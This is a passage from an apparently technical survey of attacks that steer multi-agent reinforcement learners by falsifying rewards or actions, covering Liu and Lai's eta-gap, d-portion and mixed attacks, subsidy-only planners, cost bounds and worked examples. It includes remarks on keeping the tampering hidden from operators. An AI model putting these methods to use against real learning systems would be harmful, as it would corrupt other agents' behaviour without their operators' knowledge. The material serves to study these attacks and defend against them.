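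The disguise is imperfect because the designer draws each player's result separately, so both may be told that they won. A player who saw Rock beat the opponent's Paper would also have reason to be suspicious, so the method relies on players seeing only their own results. If the target were a tie, replacing it with a coin flip between a win and a loss would cost 1 per player in every round. To keep the cost low, the designer would have to leave the target's reward unchanged and randomise only the others.

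### Changing one agent's rewards

These methods all require access to every agent's rewards. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, showed that access to one agent can be enough to shift the whole group's behavior, though with less control over the result. The games they study have continuous actions, such as how much each competing firm produces, and satisfy strong monotonicity, a condition that guarantees a single Nash equilibrium.

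The attacker reports to its victim the reward for an action shifted by δ from the one the victim took, plus a correction. The victim settles at a distance δ from its true best response, and the other agents adjust to its new behaviour. The attacker picks the correction so that the false reward equals the true one once the victim has settled. The per-round cost of the attack then shrinks as the group converges, much as the cost of the interior design vanishes when everyone complies. Against agents whose average squared distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/√t, the total cost is at most of order T^(5/6). An attacker that knows how each agent's incentives depend on the others' actions can also predict roughly which way the group will move.

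### A planner that can only pay

A government that wants more volunteers faces the same mathematical problem as the mafia boss, but it may be able to pay subsidies but not impose taxes. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2023) studies such a planner, who wants to move learners to a better equilibrium with payments whose average tends to zero over time.

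The stag hunt is a typical case. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma et al., 2024) uses a version in which two agents earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt and also for both to gather, and learners often end up gathering.

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues' planner pays a small bonus b to every agent that plays its target action, and a further 1 if at least one other agent does not play its own. The larger payment compensates an agent when others do not comply. In the stag hunt's original units, this payment is 5, so an agent that hunts alone receives 5 plus the bonus, compared with 2 for gathering. If its partner also hunts, it still receives 5 plus the bonus, compared with 4 for gathering. When the target is an equilibrium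 without randomisation, this rule makes each target action better than any other by at least b.

A small bonus lets agents stray more often, which triggers the larger payment, while a large bonus is expensive because the planner pays it in every compliant round. If regret is of order √T, the best bonus is of order T^(−1/4). The average payment and the share of rounds off target then shrink at that rate too, so total payments are of order T^(3/4). This matches the boundary design, where the designer also has to give something away even when the agents comply. The planner needs the bonus when agents would otherwise be indifferent. In the stag hunt, hunting is already better by 1 when the partner hunts, so the planner could do without the bonus, and total payments would then be of order √T.

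Both papers build on work by Monderer and Tennenholtz, who showed that a planner can make such an equilibrium (weakly) dominant with promises it never has to keep. In their setting, players know the game and can work out the consequences of the promises. Learners have to discover these consequences by trial and error, so the planner has to keep some of its promises in the early rounds.

A planner's inability to tax agents matters most when the target is not an equilibrium. If everyone volunteers in the volunteer's dilemma, each agent could gain 1 by holding back, so a planner that can only pay would have to give each of the three agents at least 1 in every round. Ma and colleagues' designer, who can also reduce the reward for holding back, spent 0.05 per round in the longest runs. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues,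 2025) proves that some targets in a two-player investment game need constant payments in every round, even if the planner also controls what the players learn about market conditions. An attacker can therefore reach arbitrary targets with little spending because it can lower rewards.

Targets that involve randomising are a further difficulty. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two agents earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they do not, and the planner wants the equilibrium in which both choose at random. Payments that average out to zero cannot achieve this unless the planner also recommends actions to the agents, who then learn that following the recommendations is in their interest.

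### Why a fixed total budget fails

The planner's average payment can shrink to zero, but its total payment must keep growing. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents gain by coordinating on either Left or Right, and a planner with a total budget of B prefers Right. They describe a pair of learners that defeats this planner.

For the first B² rounds, the learners play any equilibrium of the game that includes the planner's payments. After that, they play Left whenever both playing Left is still an equilibrium. If the payments on offer mean it is not, some combination of actions must carry payments of more than 1/2, and the learners play that combination and collect them. This can happen at most 2B times before the budget runs out. The learners' regret (scaled by the largest possible reward) is therefore at most 2B, which is below 2√T because T is already larger than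 B². They count as no-regret learners, yet they play Left in all but B² + 2B rounds. With a budget of 100, the exceptions total 10,200 rounds, or about 1 percent of a run of a million.

The proof works because a no-regret learner may accumulate regret of order √T, which eventually exceeds any fixed budget. Taxes would not help the planner. To make Left unstable, it would still have to change some reward by a fixed minimum, and the learners could then use up the budget by playing the combination where that change takes effect.

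These learners are contrived, and many real ones would be easier to steer. Huang and colleagues object to the no-regret assumption because it lets agents behave in arbitrarily adversarial ways and usually requires them to process their whole history carefully, while people tend to rely on recent experience. They study agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards on offer. For some agents like these, a bounded total payment may well be enough. In the stag hunt, agents that gradually shift toward the action with the higher payoff will end up hunting without payment once they hunt often enough, so a planner would have to pay them only until then.

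### When the designer does not know the payoffs

The methods above all assume that the agents' original rewards are known. These rewards are hard to infer while the agents are still learning. Raising the payment for an action until the agent starts choosing it may misestimate the rewards, because a no-regret learner responds to accumulated experience and may react late. If it has so far done better than any fixed action would have, it can even ignore its incentives for a while and still have no regret.

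Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, avoid this problem by setting up a contest between the designer and the agent. After each round, the designer lowers the payment for the actions the agent favoured and raises it for the rest, keeping the sum constant. On average, the payments approach values that make all actions equally attractive, so the differences between payments offset the differences between the agent's own rewards. If two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.3 to the agent, the average payments settle near 0.75 and 1.25, which reveals the difference of 0.5. The designer can learn only these differences, but steering requires nothing more. With several agents, the designer studies one at a time and pays the others 2 per round to keep their actions fixed.

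Learning the rewards to within an error ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², and no method can improve on that rate. Over T rounds, a designer that doesn't know the game at first can then come within order T^(−1/4) per round of the best result possible for one that does.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) made the natural idea work after all. The designer tests two payment levels at a time, one on either side of its current guess, and announces a new context for each test so the agents start learning from scratch. If an agent picks the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment was roughly enough; if in at most a quarter, it was roughly too little. At least one of the two tests is always conclusive. For two players with ten actions each, the factor that multiplies 1/ε² falls from about 20 trillion in the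 2025 bound to 800, before constants. The method also extends to games with several moves in which the designer sees only how each game ended, though average payments then shrink more slowly, at a rate of T^(−1/8).

With several agents, both methods require the designer to send signals and the agents to keep a separate record of what they have learned under each signal. A government or an online platform could perhaps arrange this, but an attacker that secretly alters rewards usually cannot, so it has to learn about the game from whatever actions the agents take.

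## Changing only rewards when the game has several steps

An attacker who changes only rewards cannot control the next state. In a game with several steps, an agent may therefore accept a low false reward now to reach a state where it can earn more. Whether the attacker can prevent this with little tampering depends on how low a reward the attacker can report.

### Rewards outside the normal range

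With no limit on rewards, the attack that Liu and Lai mention, a reward of −H for every non-target action, is always cheap in the long run. To see why, suppose an agent departs from its target action at step h and follows the target policy afterwards. No later step pays more than 1, so from step h onward it earns at most −H + (H − h) = −h. Complying would have earned it at least 0. Each departure therefore costs the agent at least 1, whatever the others do, and the argument from regret to attack cost applies. (Rewards now span a range of H + 1 instead of 1, which scales up the regret bound but does not change how it grows with T.)

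Such a reward is easy to notice, and the agents may not believe it. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learners who know the range of possible rewards can use it to rule out implausible games. It is harder to steer the agents with false rewards that average between 0 and 1, as the true ones do.

### A game where reward changes are never cheap

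Liu and Lai's Theorem 2 says that under this restriction, some games have target policies that no reward-only attack can install both efficiently and successfully. Their proof uses a game with two agents, two steps and three states. Both agents always earn the same average reward:

| State | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ (first step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
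| s₂ (second step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| s₃ (second step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every episode starts in s₁. If both agents defect there, they move to s₂ with probability 0.9 and to s₃ with probability 0.1. After any other joint action, they move to s₂ with probability 0.1 and to s₃ with probability 0.9. Agents that defect receive low rewards in s₂ and high rewards in s₃.

The attacker wants both agents to defect in every state. If the three states were separate one-step games, the interior design would work in each, because the target rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 all lie inside the allowed range.

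The trouble is that actions in the first step affect rewards in the second. Agents that always defect earn 0.2 in the first step and usually end up in the poor state, where they earn 0.1. They average 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in the second step, for a total of 0.38. If agent 1 instead cooperates in s₁ and defects afterwards, while agent 2 always defects, they usually reach the rich state and average 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 in the second step. Even if the attacker cuts agent 1's first reward to 0, agent 1 earns 0.82 this way, compared with 0.38 by always defecting. To make defecting better for agent 1, the attacker would have to report a first reward below −0.44 for cooperating.

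An attacker who stays within the range therefore has to change rewards that the agents receive when they comply. Liu and Lai first allow for small changes in the second step. If the attacker can change the reward for mutual defection by at most 0.1 in each state, it can raise the reward to 0.2 in s₂ and lower it to 0.8 in s₃. Even then, an agent that cooperates in s₁ raises its chance of reaching s₃ from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48 to its expected reward. The reward for mutual defection in s₁ must therefore be at least 0.48 higher than the reward for cooperating alone. Since the latter cannot be below 0, the attacker has to raise the reward for mutual defection from 0.2 to at least 0.48.

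That adds 0.28 to each agent's reward in every episode where both comply, and a successful attack makes them comply in nearly all episodes. Over 10 million episodes, the changes for the two agents add up to about 5.6 million. An attacker who changes the second-step rewards by more than 0.1 can avoid some of these changes, but must then make the larger second-step changes whenever complying agents reach the state in question.

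The attacker can bring the cost below 0.28 by making larger changes in the second step. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines an "online cost" that weights each reward change by how often agents encounter it under the target policy. By this measure, the best state to change is s₃, which agents who always defect reach in only a tenth of episodes. If the attacker cuts the reward for mutual defection there from 0.9 to 0.35 and leaves the other target rewards alone, complying and cooperating first both earn 0.325. A slightly larger cut makes complying better. The cost is about 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 per agent per episode, a fifth of the earlier figure. No other combination of changes has a lower cost, but the total for two agents over 10 million episodes is still 1.1 million, and it grows in proportion to T.

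So the attack can still succeed under the limit on rewards, but not at low cost. In all three states, the attacker could report a reward of 1 to any agent that defects and 0 to any that cooperates. Every state would then be worth the same to an agent that complies. This would cost 1.62 per agent per episode.

Wu and colleagues proved a corresponding result for agents that learn from a fixed data set instead of from live play. Their attacker can make the agents learn any deterministic policy while keeping all rewards between −b and b, as long as the data contain enough examples of every joint action in every state at every step. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

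An attacker who alters a data set changes each entry only once, while an online attacker must change rewards again every time the agents comply. However, the data-set attacker may have to correct an agent's rewards for every combination of the others' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. An online attacker avoids much of this work because the agents soon stop playing most of these combinations.

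### Why a fading advantage does not help

The fading advantage of the boundary design worked in rock-paper-scissors because the designer could lower the reward of every alternative to −1, the same as the target's. The player was then indifferent, so a very small bonus was enough to make the player prefer the target.

In Liu and Lai's game, even after the attacker has lowered the alternative as far as it can, cooperating in s₁ is still better by 0.44. An attacker who relies on a bonus for mutual defection in s₁ must therefore keep the bonus at least that large. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.8, the most that fits in the range, and shrinks like t^(−0.2), as in the rock-paper-scissors tests. It falls below 0.44 after about 20 episodes. An agent that kept defecting would then add regret in every episode, by an amount approaching 0.44, so a no-regret learner would eventually have to stop defecting.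 Theorem 2 covers only attacks whose rules stay fixed, but this example suggests that a gradual schedule would fail too.

The attacker might do better if it could remember the first step. It could leave the rewards in s₃ unchanged after mutual defection and withhold them from any agent that had cooperated in s₁. Complying agents would then never receive a false reward. But the rewards in s₃ would also depend on what the agents did in s₁, not only on the current state and actions, so the learners' guarantees for Markov games would no longer apply. V-learning keeps a single value estimate for s₃ regardless of how the agents got there. As cooperation in s₁ became rare, that estimate would mostly reflect visits by complying agents, so s₃ would still look worth reaching.

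A planner who can only make payments faces a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues study games with several moves in which the planner sees the players' moves but not their full strategies. If payments per round have a fixed cap, the planner cannot in general steer players, even toward the equilibrium that is best for the group. In their example, the planner would have to pay at a point in the game that players also reach when they comply, so the payments would never stop. Steering becomes possible if the cap can grow like T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. Over 100 million rounds this factor is 10, so the planner needs individual payments that are large compared with the game's own rewards, even though the average payment shrinks toward zero.

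### The η-gap attack

Some targets are within reach of cheap reward changes that stay between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai describe a class of them with their Condition 2. Let Δ_R be the difference between an agent's highest and lowest average rewards anywhere in the game. The condition requires a number η > 0 such that, for every agent i, state s and step h,

Rᵢ,ₕ(s, target) ≥ η + (H − h) Δ_R

where the left-hand side is agent i's average reward when everyone plays the target. In other words, the target must pay each agent enough that the attacker can subtract Δ_R for every remaining step, and η on top, without going below 0.

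The η-gap attack makes exactly this subtraction. If all agents choose their target actions, the attacker changes nothing. If at least one departs, each agent i receives:

- Rᵢ,ₕ(s, target) if it chose its own target action
- Rᵢ,ₕ(s, target) − η − (H − h) Δ_R if it did not

An agent that complies therefore gets the target reward for that state, even if the others don't comply. As long as it keeps complying, its average reward at each later step is one of the game's true average rewards. Not complying now could steer the group toward better states, but the agent would gain at most Δ_R per remaining step. The penalty exceeds the largest possible gain by η, so the agent always does better by complying. In a one-step game, no steps remain and H − h is 0, so the attacker reports a reward η below the target reward for any non-target action.

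Theorem 5 confirms that the target is an equilibrium of the post-attack game. It is also the only Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium if agents who follow it can reach every state at every step. Theorem 6 then bounds the expected loss and cost for learners whose regret is at most R(T):

Loss ≤ m R(T)/η  and  Cost ≤ m² R(T)/η

The cost bound has an extra factor of m because the attacker may change every agent's reward when just one agent departs from the target policy. The attacker also needs to know the average target rewards and Δ_R, so Liu and Lai present this as a white-box attack.

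### The same game with a different target

In the two-step game, average rewards range from 0.1 to 1, so Δ_R is 0.9. If the attacker wants both agents always to defect, the target policy gives a reward of only 0.2 in s₁, but the condition requires more than 0.9.

Liu and Lai also consider a target in which the agents cooperate in s₁ and s₂ but defect in s₃. It pays 1 in s₁, so the condition becomes 1 ≥ η + 0.9, and η can be at most 0.1. The second step has no later steps to allow for, and the target rewards of 1 and 0.9 easily exceed η. (This assumes that the condition applies only to states that can occur at a given step. If s₃ could also occur at the first step, its target reward of 0.9 would leave no room for a positive η.)

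With η = 0.1, an agent receives these rewards after the attack:

| State | Target action | Reward for the target action | Reward for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| s₂ | Cooperate | 1 | 0.9 |
| s₃ | Defect | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If agent 1 defects in s₁ while agent 2 cooperates, each should receive 0.5 on average. The attacker instead reports 0 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, at a cost of about 1. If both cooperate, the attacker changes nothing. For two agents and η = 0.1, the theorem limits departures to 20R(T) and the cost to 40R(T). If R(T) were √T, then over 10 million episodes the agents would depart at most about 89,000 times in 40 million choices, and the cost would be at most about 179,000. Liu and Lai's simulations of this game agree with the theory on which of the two targets the attack can reach at low cost.

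The attack is far from optimal here. Its penalty in s₁ is set to offset a future gain of 0.9, but complying agents receive 1 in s₂ and 0.9 in s₃, so an agent that changes the chance of reaching them by 0.8 can gain only 0.08. The penalty in the second step is just 0.1, although it could be much larger. An attacker who used the transition probabilities could report 0 for every departure in all three states. An agent would then lose at least 0.9 by departing, instead of 0.1, and both bounds would be nine times smaller.

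### Longer episodes

Condition 2 becomes much harder to meet as episodes get longer, because at the first step it has to allow for a gain of Δ_R at each of the H − 1 later steps. The table shows the largest Δ_R that the condition permits at the first step when η = 0.1.

| Steps per episode H | Target pays 1 | Target pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
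| 101 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

For long episodes, the attack thus has a guarantee only in games where the agents' actions hardly affect their rewards. In the can-collecting problem, which has six steps, a robot's average reward varies by 0.9 depending on its battery and on how many robots search. The target would have to yield a reward of more than 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 in the first step, so no target meets the condition.

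The false rewards are also unnatural, even though they stay between 0 and 1. At any step before the last, the attacker subtracts at least Δ_R + η from a reward no higher than the game's highest average, so the result is at least η below the lowest true average. For example, an agent that defects in s₁ of the two-step game receives 0, while no combination of actions in any state truly averages less than 0.1. If some joint action in a longer game averages 0 for an agent, the condition fails for every target. *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* (Wu, 2024) recommends using only payoffs that occur naturally in the original game, partly to avoid suspicion. An operator who knew the true averages could detect the η-gap attack, although noise in individual rewards might hide it for a while.

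However, a target that fails Condition 2 may still be reachable, because reachability depends on how much an agent can improve its future by departing from the target, while Δ_R measures how much rewards differ across the whole game. If actions had no effect on the next state, each state would be a separate one-step game, and the interior design could work for episodes of any length. The always-defect target fails because it gives a reward of only 0.2 in s₁, while an agent that cooperates there improves its expected second-step reward by 0.64.

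*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for making a policy the unique equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game by changing rewards. However, it seeks the smallest modification of the game itself rather than an attack whose cost shrinks as a share of play. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that limits on reward changes can also defeat attacks on a single learner. Liu and Lai acknowledge that their own condition is strict and may not hold in practice.

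## Changing only the agents' actions

An attacker who changes only actions can influence which state comes next, but it cannot invent rewards. If the agents choose joint action a in state s, the attacker sends the environment some joint action a′ instead, with a probability A(a′ | s, a) that it can set. Agent i then receives, on average,

new Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ A(a′ | s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a′), summed over all a′

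The next-state probabilities are a weighted average of the same kind, so the attacker can only redirect the agents to outcomes the game already contains. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, studied such attacks on a single learner. Their example is an attacker who tampers with the signal that sets a self-driving car's braking force.

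Every reward the agents see is genuine, so an operator has no falsified rewards to detect. But the attacker cannot make any action yield less than the game's worst outcome. It also cannot always penalize only the agent that deviated from the target policy, because one joint action determines everyone's rewards. For example, if a game rewards all agents equally, it still does so under attack.

### When the target is the worst outcome

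Liu and Lai prove in their Theorem 1 that, for some target policies in some games, no action-only attack with a fixed rule is both efficient and successful. Their proof uses the one-step game described at the start, in which each agent earns 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect.

Suppose the attacker doesn't change the agents' actions when both defect, as it wants them to, so each gets a reward of 0.1. An agent that cooperates alone must not get more than that, so the attacker has to change its action to Defect every time. An agent that switches from mutual cooperation to Defect then also gets 0.1. To stop mutual cooperation from being an equilibrium, the attacker would have to make its reward lower than 0.1, but 0.1 is the lowest reward in the game. The best the attacker can do is make all four combinations of actions give 0.1.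 The agents then never have any regret, because they get the same reward whatever they do, so they have no reason to learn to defect.

To break the tie, the attacker has to raise the reward for mutual defection, which means changing the actions of agents that comply. Suppose each agent must gain at least 0.1 by defecting. Starting from mutual cooperation with a reward of 0.1, the first agent to switch must get at least 0.2, and when the second follows, both must get at least 0.3. The way to raise the reward for mutual defection from 0.1 to 0.3 with the fewest changes is to turn it into mutual cooperation in two ninths of rounds. That changes about 0.44 actions per round, or 4.4 million over 10 million rounds, and the total grows in proportion to T.

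Liu and Lai (2021) describe a single-learner attack with the same flaw. The attacker swaps the target action with the best action, so choosing either one produces the other. The learner soon settles on the target action, and the attacker must then make the swap at almost every step. The attack also does no damage, because the learner still receives the best action's reward.

Rangi and colleagues also proved that action-only attacks on a single learner can fail if the attacker never changes a target action.

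### A bonus that shrinks as the run gets longer

The cost must grow in proportion to T only if the attacker interferes with compliant agents at a constant rate. The following argument for a falling rate is not in either paper, though it uses the idea behind Ma and colleagues' fading advantage.

The attacker picks a small probability p. If both agents defect, it turns their choice into mutual cooperation with probability p. If only one defects, it does so with probability p/2. In all other cases it sends mutual defection to the environment. The agents then earn on average:

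- 0.1 + 0.9p if both defect
- 0.1 + 0.45p if one defects
- 0.1 if neither does

Each agent gains 0.45p by defecting, whatever the other does. Without the smaller bonus for a lone defector, an agent would gain nothing by defecting while the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation would remain an equilibrium.

Now let p = T^(−1/4) in a run of T rounds. If each agent's regret is at most √T, it departs from the target at most √T / (0.45p) times, or about 2.2T^(3/4). Under this rule, the attacker changes exactly one action for each departure. In rounds where both agents comply, it changes 2p actions on average, for a total of at most 2T^(3/4). Across the two agents, the whole attack therefore changes at most about 6.4T^(3/4) actions. Over 100 million rounds, that is 6.4 million of 200 million actions, or 3.2 percent, and over a trillion rounds it is 0.32 percent. An attacker that does not know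 T in advance can decrease p like t^(−1/4), where t is the current round, and still change only on the order of T^(3/4) actions against learners like EXP3.P, whose guarantee covers changing payoffs.

This does not contradict Theorem 1, which requires the target to beat the alternatives by a margin that does not shrink as the run gets longer. But it makes the theorem less of an obstacle than its counterpart for reward-only attacks, because an action-only attacker can always produce a tie by redirecting every action to the target, and a vanishing bonus can be enough to break the tie. In the three-state game, the reward-only attacker still fell short by 0.44, which no vanishing bonus can make up.

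The action-only attacker can reach the always-defect target in that game too. It applies the rule above in s₁ and s₂. In s₃, where mutual defection is not the worst outcome, it can leave compliant agents alone and punish departures with a worse outcome. Once p is below about 0.2, an agent loses at least 0.45p by departing in any state, even if the other agent does not comply. Knowing T helps because the attacker can then keep p constant. If p changed between episodes, the game would change too, and Liu and colleagues' results on changing opponents show that learners cannot always keep regret low under such conditions.

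### The d-portion attack

The attacker does not need to change the agents' rewards when the target policy is not the worst outcome. Liu and Lai state this requirement as Condition 1: in every state and at every step, some joint action must be worse than the target for every agent. A joint action is worse for an agent if it gives that agent a lower total reward over the rest of the episode, assuming that everyone follows the target policy from the next step on.

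If several joint actions qualify, the attacker picks the one that maximises the smallest loss to any agent. Liu and Lai call the resulting policy π⁻. An agent's gap at a given state and step is how much it loses under π⁻ compared with the target, and Δmin is the smallest gap anywhere in the game.

Against a single learner, the attacker can simply replace every non-target action with the worst one. With several agents, this can backfire. Suppose the target in the one-step game is now mutual cooperation, and the attacker replaces every other pair of actions with mutual defection. Every pair except the target then gives a reward of 0.1. If both agents are defecting, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never stop defecting.

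The d-portion attack avoids this by making the punishment depend on how many agents comply. If all m agents choose their target actions, the attacker does nothing. If only c of them do, it sends the target joint action to the environment with probability 1/2 + c/(2m), and π⁻ otherwise. For two agents with mutual cooperation as the target, this gives:

| Agents that comply | Probability of the target | Probability of π⁻ | Average reward for each agent |
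|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

An agent now loses 0.225 by departing from the target action, whatever the other agent does. That is a quarter of the 0.9 gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With m agents, the loss is the gap divided by 2m, so each agent has less reason to comply as the group grows. In a one-step game, the loss would double under a rule that lowered the probability of carrying out the target to 0 when nobody complies. But Liu and Lai's proof relies on the environment carrying out the target at least half the time, which keeps every state reachable.

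For games with several steps, the proof works backward from the end of the episode. At the last step there are no future rewards, so an agent that departs from the target loses at least Δmin/(2m) whatever the others do, and everyone follows the target in any equilibrium. The future value at the step before is therefore exactly what Condition 1 assumed, so departing there also loses at least Δmin/(2m), and everyone again follows the target. The same argument applies to each earlier step. By Theorem 3, the target is the only Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, as long as agents who follow it can reach every state at every step.

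Theorem 4 then gives bounds on the expected loss and cost for learners with regret of at most R(T):

Loss ≤ 2m² R(T)/Δmin  and  Cost ≤ 2m³ R(T)/Δmin

The powers of m are easiest to see in a one-step game. If each departure carries a penalty of at least Δmin/(2m), each agent departs at most 2m R(T)/Δmin times, so the group departs at most 2m² R(T)/Δmin times. The bound on the cost has another factor of m, as it does for the η-gap attack. For a given gap and regret, going from two agents to ten multiplies the bound on the loss by 25 and the bound on the cost by 125, compared with 5 and 25 for the η-gap attack.

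### The condition on later gaps

For games with several steps, Theorem 4 also requires the smallest gap at each step to be at least as large as the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps.

The reason is that the backward argument applies to an equilibrium, in which the other agents follow the target later on, but agents that are still learning do not always do so. An agent that follows the target now may reach a state where the others' mistakes reduce its reward especially sharply, in which case deviating would have been better. The condition ensures that the immediate penalty for deviating outweighs this risk.

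Liu and Lai simulated the d-portion attack on the three-state game with two targets. The first target is for the agents to always defect. Condition 1 fails for this target because mutual defection is the worst outcome in s₁ and s₂, and the attack's cost and loss grew in proportion to T. The second target is for the agents to cooperate in s₁ and s₂ and defect in s₃. Condition 1 holds for this target, and the cost and loss grew more slowly than T.

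But this second target does not meet the extra condition in Theorem 4. If both agents comply in s₁, they earn 1 there and then reach s₂ with probability 0.1 and s₃ with probability 0.9, for a total of 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.91. If both defect in s₁ and comply afterwards, they get 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.19.

| State | Target and its total reward | π⁻ and its total reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
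| s₁ | Both cooperate, 1.91 | Both defect, 1.19 | 0.72 |
| s₂ | Both cooperate, 1 | Both defect, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| s₃ | Both defect, 0.9 | One cooperates, 0.5 | 0.4 |

For the theorem to apply, the gap at the first step would have to be at least 0.9, the largest gap at the second step, but it is only 0.72. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the example that Liu and Lai use to illustrate it.

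The attack still works, which we can check directly. An agent that departs in s₁ immediately loses 0.2, and its probability of reaching s₃ falls by 0.2. Avoiding s₃ helps it most if the other agent departs in s₃ but complies in s₂. In that case, s₃ is worth 0.8 and s₂ is worth 1 to an agent that complies from then on, so the lower probability gains it 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and it still loses 0.16 overall. An agent loses 0.225 by departing in s₂ and 0.1 by departing in s₃. It therefore loses at least 0.1 each time it departs, whatever the other agent does, which limits departures to 20R(T) and the cost to 40R(T). These limits are the same as for the η-gap attack on this target, and the same as Theorem 4's formulas would give with Δmin = 0.4.

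So the extra condition is sufficient but not necessary. Liu and Lai's own proof requires the gap to exceed only (m − 1)/m of the later gaps, which is 0.45 here.

The proof also contains a slip. It shows that the sum of all the agents' regrets is at least Δmin/(2m²) times the loss, but then applies this inequality to a single agent's regret. Correcting this multiplies both bounds by m. However, an earlier step overestimates by a factor of two the harm that the other agents' later departures can do. Tightening that step brings the bounds back down to at most 4m² R(T)/Δmin for the loss and 4m³ R(T)/Δmin for the cost. The bounds therefore grow with m as Liu and Lai stated, but with a constant up to twice as large.

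Long episodes are a more serious limitation. If each gap must be at least the sum of all later ones, the required gap doubles with almost every step back from the end, so the gap at the first step must be at least 2^(H−2) times the smallest gap at the last. But no gap can exceed H, the most an agent can earn in an episode, so Δmin is at most H/2^(H−2). That limit is 0.375 for six steps but only about 0.00008 for 20. With two agents and regret of √T, Theorem 4's bound on departures over 10 million 20-step episodes is then larger than the total number of choices the agents make. The attack may still work well in a particular game of that length, as it does in the three-state game, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

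### Agents with opposed interests

Condition 1 requires a single joint action that hurts every player. A two-player zero-sum game never has one, because whatever one player loses the other gains, so the d-portion attack has no guarantee in these games.

An attacker can sometimes get around this by punishing the players separately. Suppose it wants both players in rock-paper-scissors to choose Rock every time. If only one player departs from Rock, the attacker changes that player's action to Scissors, so the player loses. If both depart, it changes both actions to Rock. Choosing Rock then always earns a player 1 more than departing, because the player ties instead of losing if the opponent chooses Rock, and wins instead of tying if the opponent departs. The attacker changes at most one action per departure and none when both players choose Rock. If each player's regret is at most R(T), the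 attacker therefore changes at most 2R(T) actions in total. Condition 1 thus leaves out some targets that an attacker can reach by changing only a few actions and nothing else.

### What the attacker needs to know and hide

The attacker must know the game's rewards and transition probabilities to work out π⁻. Against a single learner, Liu and Lai's LCB-H attack doesn't need this knowledge because it can estimate the worst action from observed play. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the d-portion attack also works only with finite sets of states and actions.

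Their own attack is on a single learner with continuous actions, which will almost never choose a target action exactly. The attacker therefore accepts any action within a set distance of the target and replaces all others with the worst one. A wider tolerance makes the target easier to find and may also increase the gap. If the accepted range is narrow, they suggest not attacking during the early episodes, because the attack makes every action outside the range lead to the same bad outcome. Without it, actions close to the range give nearly as much reward as those inside, which helps the learner find the range.

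Changing actions can also reveal the attack. In Liu and Lai's model, agents may be able to see one another's choices. If two agents see each other defect but receive the reward for mutual cooperation, they could become suspicious, unless the rewards are noisy enough to hide the mismatch. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Model and Method*, altered the actions of cooperative neural-network teams during training, but rarely enough that the other agents could not tell the changes from ordinary exploration. The attack was designed to damage the teams' performance rather than teach them a particular policy, and it reduced performance significantly.

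## Changing rewards and actions together

An attacker who changes only actions can make the agents indifferent by turning every choice into the target action, but needs something more to make them prefer the target. An attacker who changes only rewards can punish a departure at once, but cannot stop it from leading to a better state. Liu and Lai combine the two kinds of change in a mixed attack, which treats each agent separately:

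- If an agent chose its target action, the attacker leaves its action and its reward alone.
- If an agent chose anything else, the attacker replaces the choice with the target action before it reaches the environment, and then reports a reward of 0 to that agent.

Suppose the attacker wants three agents to defect, but the third cooperates. The attacker changes the third agent's action, so the environment receives three defections. The first two agents get their true rewards for three defections, and the attacker changes the third agent's reward to 0. This is a gray-box attack because the attacker needs to know the target policy, but not the game's rewards or transition probabilities.

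The false zeros lead the agents to choose the target themselves, after which the attacker has little left to do. Without them, the agents would have no reason to change their behaviour, and the attacker might have to replace their actions forever.

### What a departure costs an agent

Suppose the agents choose joint action a in state s at step h. Because the environment carries out the target whatever they choose, the total reward that agent i can expect from there on is

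1[aᵢ = target action of i] · Rᵢ,ₕ(s, target) + expected value of the next state after the target joint action

The second term does not depend on a. The first depends only on agent i's own choice, and equals the true target reward if the agent complies and 0 if it does not. An agent that deviates therefore loses exactly its target reward for that state and step. Its deviation does not affect the group's next state or the other agents' rewards.

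Adding this up over an episode gives

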